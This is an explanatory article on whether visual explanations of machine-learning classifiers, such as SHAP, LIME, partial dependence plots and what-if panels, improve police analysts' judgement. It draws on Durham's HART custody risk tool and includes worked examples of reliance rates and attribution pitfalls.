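# Visual explanations of machine learning for police analysts, and whether they improve judgement

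## Police analysts, classifiers and the test of better judgement

A transparency visualisation is a chart or interactive display meant to show a user how a machine learning model reached an output, or how the model behaves in general. Police forces use models called classifiers to link crimes, flag places or people, and sort reports. A classifier assigns a case to a category, or gives the probability of one, from the case's features, which are recorded properties such as the distance between two burglaries or a suspect's age at first offence. Designers have proposed transparency visualisations for police staff who work with classifiers, hoping that an analyst or officer who can see how a classifier uses its features will know better when to follow it and when to overrule it.

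### The people and their decisions

Intelligence analysts routinely compare recorded crimes to find groups that may share an offender or a method, a task called comparative case analysis. VALCRI, an EU-funded research project that worked with three European police forces, built software for this task. According to the *Final Report Summary* published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service, an analyst can ask the system for more crime reports like the one in hand. Learning algorithms then search the coded fields and free text, retrieve candidates and draft a comparison table. The analyst decides which crimes belong together. A false link can send detectives after the wrong person, and a missed one leaves a series of crimes looking like unrelated incidents. The project also argued for "computational transparency", meaning that analysts should be able to see the inner workings of the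 algorithms, but it developed this only as a less mature prototype.

Patrol planning differs in that each case is a place and a period of time, and the output is a ranking of places. In *RUDI*, a guide for forces that want to develop their own models, Sayer, Polajnar and Spence (2025) cite a review which found that police around the world increasingly use ranking algorithms to plan patrols and identify hotspots. They also warn that police records reflect enforcement as well as crime. An officer looking at a highlighted street therefore needs some idea of whether its recorded offences reflect how much crime happens there or how many officers have already been sent there.

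In England and Wales, a custody officer decides after an arrest whether to bail the suspect, hold them, prosecute, take no further action or use an out-of-court disposal, which deals with the offence without a prosecution. Durham Constabulary, a force in north-east England, gave its custody officers a classifier to help with this decision, and its records are unusually full.

### The Durham tool

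The Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, forecast a suspect's offending over the next 24 months. "High" risk meant a new serious offence, such as murder, wounding, robbery, a sexual offence or a firearms offence. "Moderate" meant only non-serious offending, and "low" meant no offence. Geoffrey Barnes, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge, built HART with the force from about 104,000 custody events recorded between 2008 and 2012. *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016) gives the fullest description.

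HART is a random forest, a model made up of many decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about features. In an invented example, the first question might be whether the suspect was under 18 at first offence. "Yes" leads to a question about the time since the last arrest and "no" to one about the present offence, until each branch ends in a category. The learning algorithm chooses the questions by looking for those that best separate past cases with different outcomes. A single tree tends to pick up chance patterns in the data it learned from. The forest reduces that problem by combining the results of many trees, each built from a random selection of cases and features. HART has 509 trees and 34 features, and its forecast is the category predicted by the most trees.

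The vote counts contain information that the risk category omits. Urwin prints them for nine suspects from 2013. Two of these suspects were forecast as low risk, one with 454 of the 509 votes and the other with 198 votes, against 196 for moderate and 115 for high. An officer who saw only the word "low" could not have told these forecasts apart. Both count as errors. Police later arrested the first suspect for rape and took no further action. The second faced charges of arson with intent to endanger life and grievous bodily harm, and a court found that suspect not guilty. Forecasts are scored against later arrest records, which can differ from what people did.

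Urwin checked HART against all 14,882 custody events of 2013, none of which Barnes had used to build it. The forecast matched the outcome in 62.8% of them, down from an estimated 68.5% on the original data. Someone who answered "moderate" every time would have scored about 48%. Urwin worked for the force and Barnes supervised her thesis, so the check used fresh data but was hardly independent. Overall accuracy also doesn't show which errors the model was built to avoid. The force regarded missing a serious offender as worse than a false alarm, and Barnes weighted the errors accordingly. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* that anyone using such a tool has to know about value judgements of this sort, because these determine who bears the errors. In the 2013 data, only 33.8% of the suspects HART rated high risk went on to a recorded serious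 offence, compared with 2.4% of those it rated low risk. An officer who takes "high" to mean that a serious offence is probable has misunderstood the model, and more detail about the individual suspect won't correct that. The officer needs a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves across all cases, rather than a local one, which deals with one output for one case.

A local explanation could also help officers check the information behind a forecast. Most of HART's features describe criminal history, but they also include postcode and the number of intelligence reports that the force holds on the suspect. HART counted these reports without regard to their quality or truth. The average was 1.6 reports in the low-risk group and 70.9 in the high-risk group. If a display showed an officer that this count had raised a forecast, the officer could read the reports. Officers also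 had information that HART lacked, because the tool used only Durham's own systems and not the national police databases. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) gives this as one reason why the tool could only advise.

They also explain why publishing the model itself would have achieved little. HART contains more than 4.2 million decision points, roughly 8,000 to a tree, each dependent on those above it, which is more than anyone can read in a custody suite. A usable display has to compress the model, which always leaves out some information. One way to do this is feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to an output.

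HART went into service in mid-2016, according to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*. A moderate forecast made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme meant to reduce reoffending without a prosecution. Accounts differ on when Durham police stopped using the tool. Thompson (2022), in the trade press report *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, gives September 2020, while Kent and colleagues give the period of use as 2018 to 2021. *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, by Fair Trials, a campaign group that wants such tools banned, counts 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people between 2016 and 2021, although its figures for the three forecast categories add up to 400 more assessments. All three sources report the force's explanation that it could not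 spare the resources to keep refining the model and to meet the demands of ethical and legal oversight. The official record *Hampshire and Thames Valley Police DARAT* describes a newer tool, for domestic abuse risk, as still in development and not yet in operational use.

### Trust, understanding, reliance and accuracy

In the preliminary results that Thompson reports, HART forecast only slightly better than the officers it advised. For people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017, HART was right 53.8% of the time and custody officers 52.2%. Fair Trials likens HART's accuracy to flipping a coin, which is unfair because the forecast has three possible answers. Still, HART's margin over the officers is smaller than the wider literature would suggest. Kent and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 31 studies to support the view that risk tools generally outperform unstructured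 human judgement.

The more important limitation here is that this comparison includes only the officer alone and the model alone. It gives no figures for officers who have seen the forecast, with or without an explanation. A researcher needs to compare those two conditions to show that displaying an explanation improves judgement, and would want the officer-alone and model-alone results as benchmarks.

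Researchers also have to choose which outcomes to compare, and four are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, the user's willingness to depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Understanding is the ability to say correctly how the model works or behaves. Researchers can test it by asking users to predict the model's output for a new case, or to name a change in the features that would alter that output. Reliance is a behaviour, and refers to whether the user follows the recommendation. Decision accuracy is the share of the user's final decisions that are correct.

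None of these guarantees the next. An officer can trust HART completely while believing that "high" means "more likely than not". Another can fully understand the voting and the tilt and still be unable to tell which of today's forecasts are wrong.

Appropriate reliance means following a recommendation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. There are two ways to fall short, and each has its own rate:

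- The over-reliance rate is the number of wrong recommendations that users follow, divided by the number of wrong recommendations.
- The under-reliance rate is the number of right recommendations that users reject, divided by the number of right recommendations.

A single figure for "agreement with the system" cannot replace these measures, because their denominators differ. For example, a hypothetical classifier labels 100 pairs of burglaries "same offender" or "different offenders" and is right about 80 of them. One group of users works with display A and another with display B.

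| | Display A | Display B | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 76 | 72 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 19 | 10 | 20 |
| Agreement with the classifier | 95 | 82 | 100 |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Over-reliance rate | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 77 | 82 | 80 |

With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation produces a correct decision. Users of A therefore make 76 + 1 = 77 correct decisions, and users of B make 72 + 10 = 82. In general, if the classifier makes R right and W wrong recommendations, and u and o are the under-reliance and over-reliance rates, then

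correct decisions = R(1 − u) + W(1 − o).

The user improves on the classifier alone only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce, which means W(1 − o) must be larger than Ru. Users of A correct one mistake and introduce four, while users of B correct ten and introduce eight, so only users of B improve on the classifier.

Users of display A follow 95% of the right recommendations and 95% of the wrong ones, so they are not telling the two apart and would have done better to accept everything. Users of B accept 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. They reject good advice more often than users of A do, but the bad advice they reject more than makes up for it. A would still look better if the displays were judged by how often users agree with the recommendations, and it might well do better on a trust questionnaire too.

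The arithmetic is harder with real tools. HART had three categories, so an officer who rightly rejected "high" could still choose "low" when the answer was "moderate". Some errors also matter more than others. If the eight correct recommendations that users of B rejected had all concerned a violent serial offender, few detectives would prefer B just because it led to five more correct decisions.

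### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Two well-known biases lead people away from appropriate reliance. Automation bias is letting a machine's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Sayer and colleagues think it is a particular danger where officers do not understand the reasons for an output and have heard that algorithms outperform people. They add that officers may lose the skill to judge for themselves over the years. Confirmation bias is accepting information more readily when it agrees with what one already believes. Sayer and colleagues cite the Dutch police experiments described later, in which officers tended to ignore recommendations that went against their professional judgement, even with an explanation attached.

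Automation bias and confirmation bias lead to different errors. Under automation bias, the over-reliance rate is high and the under-reliance rate is low, regardless of what the officer would have thought unaided, so decision accuracy moves towards the classifier's. Under confirmation bias, the errors follow the officer's earlier opinion. The officer accepts a wrong recommendation that matches a mistaken hunch and rejects a correct one that contradicts it. In the extreme case, with two possible answers, the officer always makes the same decision as they would have made unaided, and the classifier and its display change nothing except perhaps the officer's confidence.

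For several weeks in late 2016, the Durham force had custody officers enter their own forecasts without seeing HART's. Urwin compared the two sets of forecasts for 888 custody events and found that they agreed in 56.2%. Chance alone would have produced about 45% agreement, given how often the officers and HART used each category. The agreement can't reflect reliance on HART, because the officers hadn't seen its forecasts. The two differed most at the top of the scale, where HART rated 134 suspects high risk and the officers agreed on 14 of them. Oswald and colleagues say that officers avoided both extremes, though in Urwin's sample they chose "low" slightly more often than HART did.

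If the force had then revealed the forecasts, officers wholly subject to automation bias would have moved the other 120 suspects to high, while those wholly subject to confirmation bias would have moved none. If the 2013 accuracy still held, about a third of HART's high forecasts were correct, so either response would have been wrong for many suspects. A useful display would have helped officers identify that third.

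A display can therefore reduce one bias while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse. A chart that makes a recommendation look well-founded may persuade an officer who would otherwise reject sound advice, but it may also reassure one who was about to accept bad advice. Experimenters can separate the two biases only if they record each participant's own judgement before showing the recommendation, as Durham did.

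### What each kind of evidence can show

Validation studies such as Urwin's compare a classifier's outputs with recorded outcomes to establish how often the classifier is wrong and in which direction. Researchers need this information to calculate a rate of over-reliance, but the studies do not involve people using a display.

Most of the displays built for police come from design studies, in which a team builds a tool with its intended users and reports the design and their feedback, usually without a control group. These studies are useful for learning what analysts want from a system and which charts confuse them. The VALCRI team evaluated its software with 214 officers from 50 agencies in the project's last nine months. This gathered many professional opinions, but opinion about a tool is closest to trust in the list above. Testing whether a display helps analysts link crimes more accurately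 requires a comparison with similar analysts who work on the same cases without it.

In controlled experiments, researchers assign participants at random to different displays, use cases with known answers, and plant errors among the recommendations so that they can calculate both rates. These experiments are less realistic than police work. Participants usually have a few minutes per case and nothing at stake, and the "known answer" may itself be an arrest record. Police participants have the relevant professional habits but are hard to recruit in large numbers. Members of the public are easy to recruit, so experiments with them can detect smaller effects of a display, but people with no policing experience have weaker prior judgements for confirmation bias to reinforce.

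Pooled analyses combine many experiments into an average effect. They guard against reading too much into one striking result, and they can suggest which conditions are associated with success. But the experiments may use tasks and displays so different that the average describes none of them well.

Unlike experiments, interviews and observation can show whether officers open the display at all on a busy shift and what their supervisors expect when an officer and a classifier disagree. Fieldworkers can rarely tell what an officer would have decided without the tool. But they can stay for a long time, which matters because the loss of skill that Sayer and colleagues worry about would take years to appear.

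## How feature displays are computed, and what they leave out

Designers can use several standard calculations to show how a classifier uses its features. Some produce global explanations and others local ones, and each leaves out something different. A user who doesn't know what is missing can read the chart correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

The calculations are easiest to compare on a classifier small enough to print in full. Suppose a classifier gives the probability that two burglaries share an offender, based on three yes/no features: whether the entry method was the same (A), whether the burglaries were near each other (B), and whether they happened close together in time (C). With three such features, there are only eight kinds of pair.

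| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 |
| A and B | 0.60 |
| A and C | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 0.70 |

An output of 0.50 or more counts as "same offender". A shared entry method adds 0.20 on its own and a short distance adds 0.10, but together they add 0.50, which is 0.20 more than their separate effects combined. The extra 0.20 is reasonable. Many burglars force back doors and many burglaries happen near one another, but two forced back doors in the same street are less likely to be a coincidence.

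### Ranked bars for the whole model

Permutation importance measures how much worse a classifier performs when one feature carries no information. The analyst or developer takes cases with known outcomes and records the classifier's average error. They then shuffle one column of the data, so that each pair of burglaries receives the distance that belongs to some other pair, and run the classifier again:

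importance of a feature = average error with its column shuffled − average error with its true column.

If a classifier gets 80 of 100 pairs right with the true distances and 70 right after the distances are shuffled, the importance of distance is 10 percentage points. The usual chart has one bar for each feature, with the longest at the top.

This is a global explanation, and it omits the direction of the effect. An analyst can also learn little from it about the pair on screen. A rare tool mark might be decisive in the few cases where it appears and still get a very short bar. The ranking also depends on how error is measured. Barnes weighted HART's errors, so a chart based on plain accuracy could have ranked the model's features in an order that didn't match the force's priorities.

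Correlated features cause a more serious problem. Hooker and Mentch (2019) point out in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that shuffling creates cases that could not exist, such as pregnant men. In a custody model, it might create a 19-year-old who first offended at 40. The classifier was not trained on such people, yet its outputs for them count towards the importance score.

Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, so that they knew how much each feature mattered. They gave two of the features a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked those two above three others with the same weight, and often above a feature whose weight was 20% larger. Linear regression ranked the features correctly. The error therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a combination that Hooker and Mentch describe as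 very common.

A smaller simulation showed the cause, using two correlated features of which only one affected the outcome. The forest learned this relationship well where it had data. In the empty regions, where one feature was high and the other low, each tree used an average from whichever populated region its branches reached. The forest's outputs there varied with the irrelevant feature, and shuffling moved many cases into those regions.

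Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose ways to keep the shuffled cases realistic. One method predicts the feature from all the others and shuffles only the part that the prediction misses. A transformation keeps the new values within the range of the real ones. The score measures the information that only this feature carries, so if two features nearly duplicate each other, both can get short bars even though the classifier depends heavily on what they share. A designer has to decide which of these quantities the user needs, and should name it on the chart.

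### Curves for one feature at a time

A partial dependence plot shows whether the classifier's average output rises or falls as a feature changes. The software sets the feature to one value in every case, averages the classifier's outputs, and repeats this for the next value. The results are drawn as a line, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and the average output on the vertical.

For the invented classifier, the software would set distance to "long" in every pair and then to "short". The output rises by 0.30 for pairs with the same entry method and by 0.10 for the others. If half the pairs share an entry method, the average rise is 0.20, although no individual pair has that rise.

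*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced individual conditional expectation plots to deal with this. These plots show a separate line for each case, and the partial dependence curve is the average of those lines. Here they would show two groups of lines, one steep and one shallow, and an analyst could ask what distinguishes them. With thousands of cases, the lines overlap too much to read, so designers usually draw a random selection.

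Both plots have the problem of impossible cases, because they vary one feature across its whole range while holding the others fixed. Accumulated local effects plots reduce this problem by dividing the range into short intervals, such as 1.0 to 1.2 kilometres, and using only the cases that fall inside each one. The software calculates how much each case's output changes between the two ends of its interval, averages the changes within each interval, and adds up the averages from left to right. Borgonovo and colleagues base one of their importance measures on this design because every artificial case stays close to a real one. The curve is still an average, so it can hide the two bundles, as partial dependence does.

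### Signed bars for one case: LIME

A police user usually wants to know about the case at hand. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the classifier's outputs, not its inner workings.

LIME makes many altered copies of the case, in which some features are missing or different, and runs the classifier on each. It gives every copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Then it fits a simple linear formula g to the classifier's outputs f by minimising

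Σ w(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², with w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here x is the case, z is an altered copy, D is the distance between them, and σ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. LIME limits the formula to a few features. Each feature's coefficient is shown as a bar that points one way if the feature raises the output and the other way if it lowers it.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen messages. The bars showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A classifier that sorts crime reports might rely on a phrase from one station's report template in the same way, and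 analysts could not tell this from the overall accuracy figure.

The setting σ affects the bars more than a user of the chart would guess. If the software weights all eight kinds of pair equally, the bars for a pair with features A, B and C are 0.325, 0.20 and 0.075 respectively. If it puts nearly all the weight on the pair itself and the three that differ from it in one feature, the bars are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. These longer bars are accurate for small changes to this pair but wrong for larger ones. For a pair with none of the three features, the formula behind them gives a probability of −0.15, while the classifier gives 0.10.

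Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a straight line can't be faithful to a classifier that bends sharply even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the line fits and showing the result to the user, who otherwise can't tell a badly fitting explanation from a good one.

### Signed bars for one case: Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed the version called SHAP, in which the players are features and the winnings are the classifier's output. The attribution for feature i is

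φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, where n is the total number of features and |S| is the number in S. The value v(S) is the output when the features in S have the values of the case and the rest have the values of a baseline, which is whatever the case is compared with. Here the baseline is a pair with none of the three features, so v(S) can be read from the table of outputs.

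The formula amounts to adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. Three features can be added in six orders. Entry method comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in the other two, once after B and once after C.

| Already present | Weight | Change when A joins |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| B | 1/6 | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 |
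| C | 1/6 | 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45 |

The weighted sum for A is 0.325. Adding distance (B) raises the output by 0.10 on its own, 0.30 after A, 0.10 after C and 0.30 after both, which gives a weighted sum of 0.20. Adding time (C) raises it by 0.05 on its own, 0.10 after A, 0.05 after B and 0.10 after both, which gives 0.075. The three attributions add up to 0.60, the difference between the output for this pair, 0.70, and the baseline, 0.10.

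Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The numbers sum to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature that is absent from the case gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its number does not fall (consistency). This proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal, because LIME's usual settings can violate local accuracy and consistency.

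Exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation as features are added, since a model with HART's 34 features has about 17 billion sets of features to go through. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of these sets. For forests, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a shortcut called TreeSHAP as exact and fast enough for practical use.

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) explains that the chart conventionally sorts the bars by size, regardless of sign. The sign shows whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Developers often make a global chart by averaging the absolute values of the same numbers over many cases. *φ-Table* (2025) objects that the resulting ranking omits direction, uncertainty and stability.

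### What the three bars hide

Suppose an analyst looks at the bars for the linked pair, then learns that one address was wrong and the burglaries were far apart. Subtracting the distance bar of 0.20 from 0.70 gives 0.50, which still counts as "same offender". But the classifier's output for a pair with A and C is 0.40, which is too low to count.

The subtraction fails because entry method and distance together produce 0.20 that neither produces alone, and the Shapley formula gives half of this to each. A fuller account of the 0.60 would be:

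- A alone, 0.20
- B alone, 0.10
- C alone, 0.05
- A and B together, an extra 0.20
- A and C together, an extra 0.05

A second classifier that starts at 0.10 and simply adds 0.325 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.075 for C would produce the same chart for this pair. With the corrected address, its output would be 0.50, so the analyst's subtraction would have been right. The user cannot tell from the bars which of the two classifiers produced them.

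Designers could also draw bars for pairs of features, but 34 features make 561 pairs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead proposes attributions to groups of features, and gives a proof that one group of correlated features is enough to make attribution to individual features fail. A crime-linking display might then have one bar for all the location features. The designer would still have to choose the groups, and the display could still leave out effects between them.

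### Baselines and correlated features

Each Shapley bar depends on the baseline the case is compared with, and changing the baseline can change the chart completely. If the analyst had searched only among burglaries with the same entry method, a natural baseline would be a pair with A present and an output of 0.30. The bar for entry method would disappear, the bar for distance would grow to 0.30 and the bar for time to 0.10, although the pair, the classifier and the output would be the same as before. The original chart explains why this pair scores higher than two burglaries with nothing in common, while the new one would explain why it scores higher than the other search results, which may well be what the analyst wanted to know.

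Designers usually fill in the missing features from a data set and average the outputs, rather than use a single baseline case. Two methods are common. The interventional method draws the missing values from the whole data set, whatever the known features are. The conditional method draws them only from cases that match the known features.

The interventional and conditional methods can produce very different bars for the same output. In an invented example, a classifier outputs 0.70 when the entry method matches and 0.10 when it doesn't, and ignores whether the tool marks match. Half the pairs in the data match on both features and half on neither. The average output is therefore 0.40, and the bars for a pair that matches on both must add up to 0.30. The interventional method gives all 0.30 to entry method. The conditional method gives 0.15 to each feature, because a user who knew only that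 the tool marks matched could infer that the entry method did too.

If the ignored feature were a suspect's ethnicity, the choice of method would determine whether the chart appeared to show discrimination. The conditional method would give ethnicity a bar even though the classifier doesn't use it. The interventional method would give it a value of zero, even if the classifier relied on a near-perfect proxy for ethnicity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that the two methods can give contradictory explanations on ordinary tables of data. It recommends the interventional version of TreeSHAP as the default, and a discussion of the conditional version where the correlation is structural. But the interventional method runs the classifier on combinations of feature values that may never occur, a weakness it shares with permutation importance. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional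 method and then offer the assumption of independent features as a simplification, so a chart labelled "SHAP" could use either method.

Feature displays can fail even when the features are uncorrelated. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes families of models in which the feature that determines the output gets a bar of zero, while irrelevant features get nonzero bars. For example, suppose a risk score runs from 0 to 4. Suspects on a supervision programme always score 1. Everyone else scores 4 after a recent arrest and 0 without one. The four combinations of supervision and recent arrest are equally common, so the average score is 1.5.

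For a suspect who is on the programme and has no recent arrest, being on the programme lowers the expected score from 1.5 to 1 when nothing else is known. When the clean recent record is already known, being on the programme raises the expected score from 0.5 to 1. The two changes cancel, so the bar for the programme is zero. The clean record gets −0.5, although a new arrest would leave this suspect's score at 1. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes the same cancelling effect and notes that it does not affect global measures built from contributions that are never negative. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the fault to the choice of v, the averaged output, and not to Shapley's formula. A different choice of v might therefore fix the problem, but the standard version still has it.

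*MinShap* (2026) also shows that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the other features are known. In its example, one feature influences a second, which influences a third, and only the third directly influences the outcome. A police force that simplified its model by dropping the features with the shortest bars might therefore keep the wrong ones.

### When the methods disagree

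A developer who is unsure about one chart might compare it with another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports such a comparison, using data that included the records of 4,937 defendants assessed with COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending. The researchers trained models to predict the tool's high or low rating, not actual reoffending, from seven features. They then applied six attribution methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP.

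For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank features in opposite orders. The methods agreed more on which features belonged in the top five, but this is a weak test because any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, a simpler model that weights and adds the features.

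Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom often encountered such disagreements in their work. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Disagreement between charts does not prove that any of them is wrong. LIME with two settings gave two sets of bars for the burglary pair, and both were accurate about something. But a display normally shows only one set, so police users can't know that another reasonable method would have ranked the features differently. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that the explainers agree. This would make the charts more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

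Running LIME or Kernel SHAP twice on the same case can also give slightly different bars, because both methods rely on random samples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this variation, then tested the effect of replacing exact age with age bands. The replacement changed between 0.8% and 5.8% of classifications, but it materially changed the SHAP attribution in a large majority of cases. The change in the age bar exceeded the method's random variation in all six conditions for Kernel SHAP, but in only two for LIME.

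The order of the features hardly changed, and for LIME, re-running the method changed the order more than the age bands did. So a user might reasonably rely more on the order of the bars than on their length. But length also matters, because people may treat a long bar for age or race as a sign of an ethical or legal problem.

Researchers have not settled whether LIME or SHAP is more stable. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that removes features one by one. It found Kernel SHAP the least robust, although its worst cases were milder than those of the removal method. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), SHAP was more stable than LIME in a tool for detecting unequal treatment. The tests used different data and measures of stability, and SHAP comes in several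 versions, so a police force would need to repeat the test on its own classifier.

### What no set of bars can guarantee

Better software could reduce random variation, but it could not remove a limit identified in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). The paper's results apply to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP. A method is complete if its bars add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average. It is linear if, when a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the bar it would have had on its own.

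The idea behind the proof is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose a classifier uses only the number of days between two burglaries, and gives a pair ten days apart an output of 0.40. If the average output over all pairs is also 0.40, the SHAP bar is zero. The output could rise steeply, fall steeply or stay flat around ten days, because its values for much longer or shorter gaps can still bring the average to 0.40. The bar is zero in all three cases, so an analyst can't infer the local slope from it.

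Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many features. A user may try to tell from the bar alone whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Across all models in a moderately rich class, the user cannot guarantee a better trade-off between the two possible mistakes than random guessing. The bar's sign and size do not settle the question, because a feature with a positive bar may not raise the output when its value increases, and a feature with a zero bar may still be relevant.

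Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the problem extends beyond the worst case. For one very simple family of curves, they prove that the bar has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five of tables and three of images. In almost all the tests, SHAP did about as well as guessing at identifying the direction of an effect or whether a feature mattered locally. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but not reliably.

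The theorems apply to features with many possible values, such as days or metres, not to yes/no features like those in the burglary example. They also assume that the class of models includes functions made of sloping straight pieces. The output of a random forest such as HART changes in steps, so the main theorem as written does not cover it, although the single-feature argument works equally well with steps. The difficulty does not arise if a model is a weighted sum of its features.

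A Shapley bar describes how an output came to differ from a baseline. An analyst who doubts a record often needs to know how the output would change if a fact in the case were different, and the bar cannot reliably show that.

### Asking "what if"

Changing a fact and running the classifier again tests directly whether that fact affects the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated querying and show that, with enough runs, it can be made as reliable as the user likes. Assuming a limit on how sharply the output can change, they calculate that checking ten features for sensitivity to small changes could take roughly 20,000 runs if the check is to raise no false alarms and catch over 90% of real effects.

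A what-if panel lets a user perform the same operation on screen. In Google's What-If Tool, for example, a user can edit the features of a case and see the new output, or look up the most similar recorded case that the classifier put in another category. A counterfactual explanation automates the search by finding the smallest change that would alter the case's classification. The single changes for the linked pair of burglaries are as follows.

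| Change to the pair | New output | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Different entry method | 0.25 | Different offenders |
| Long distance | 0.40 | Different offenders |
| Far apart in time | 0.60 | Same offender |

The link depends on the entry method and the distance, but it would still hold if the recorded time were wrong. This is useful to an analyst because householders who return from a holiday often can't say when the burglary happened.

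What-if panels also leave things out. Finding the smallest change requires a common scale, so somebody has to decide whether 500 metres is a larger change than three days. Several counterfactuals may be equally small, as they are here, and software that displays only one gives the impression that nothing else matters. An edited case, like a shuffled one, may describe an impossible situation. Users also try only the changes they think of, so a user who favours one suspect could stop at the first result that fits.

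Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2022), in *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 27 people with experience of machine learning which visualisations would increase trust in a model. Most gave the top score to what-if exploration, among other uses. Feature importance was also popular, but support for it was less strong. Almost all respondents came from computer science, so the survey is weak evidence of what an investigator would want.

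### What a model uses and what causes crime

A what-if panel shows how a forecast changes when the classifier's input is changed. If deleting half of a suspect's intelligence reports lowers the forecast, this shows that the classifier uses the number of reports. It doesn't show that the reports make anyone offend, or that the police would prevent an offence by writing fewer of them. None of the displays in this section shows what causes offending.

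*Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, meaning the effects of changing one feature while the others keep the values they had. But if a suspect found a job, their address and the time since their last arrest might also change, and those changes would alter the forecast too. A total dependence plot includes these indirect effects, but someone must first supply a model of what causes what. Police forces seldom have a model that everyone accepts, and an error in it would carry over into the chart.

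The gap matters most when officers decide how to respond to a forecast, because an attribution provides no evidence about which intervention would reduce the risk.

### Rules, trees and models that need no separate explanation

Rule tables and tree diagrams show combinations of features, which single bars and curves hide. A reader can follow "same entry method, short distance, therefore same offender" without any arithmetic. If the classifier is one small tree, the diagram shows the whole model. For a forest, designers can show the real branches or build a substitute model.

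iForest is a visual analytics tool that shows the real branches. It groups the paths that a case takes through the trees of a random forest, so that the user can see which ones lead to each category. Every case takes one path through every tree, which in HART would be 509 paths, and the grouping necessarily loses detail.

RuleMatrix builds a substitute for the classifier, often called a surrogate. It runs the classifier on many cases, then fits a list of rules to the classifier's outputs rather than to the true outcomes. The display is a grid with rules as rows and features as columns. The user reads from the top, and each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule matched.

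The main measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the classifier. A surrogate with high fidelity can still fail on the most important cases. Suppose a classifier rates 50 of 1,000 suspects as high risk, and the surrogate matches it on everyone else but never gives a high rating. The surrogate's fidelity is 95%, but it explains none of the high-risk ratings, which officers care about most.

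In *Visual Analytics For Machine Learning*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2023) reviewed 143 papers on visual tools for machine learning. They found that 81 were specifically about deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks. The other 62 dealt with classic models, such as decision trees, or with methods that work on any model, and these are the relevant ones for a tool like HART.

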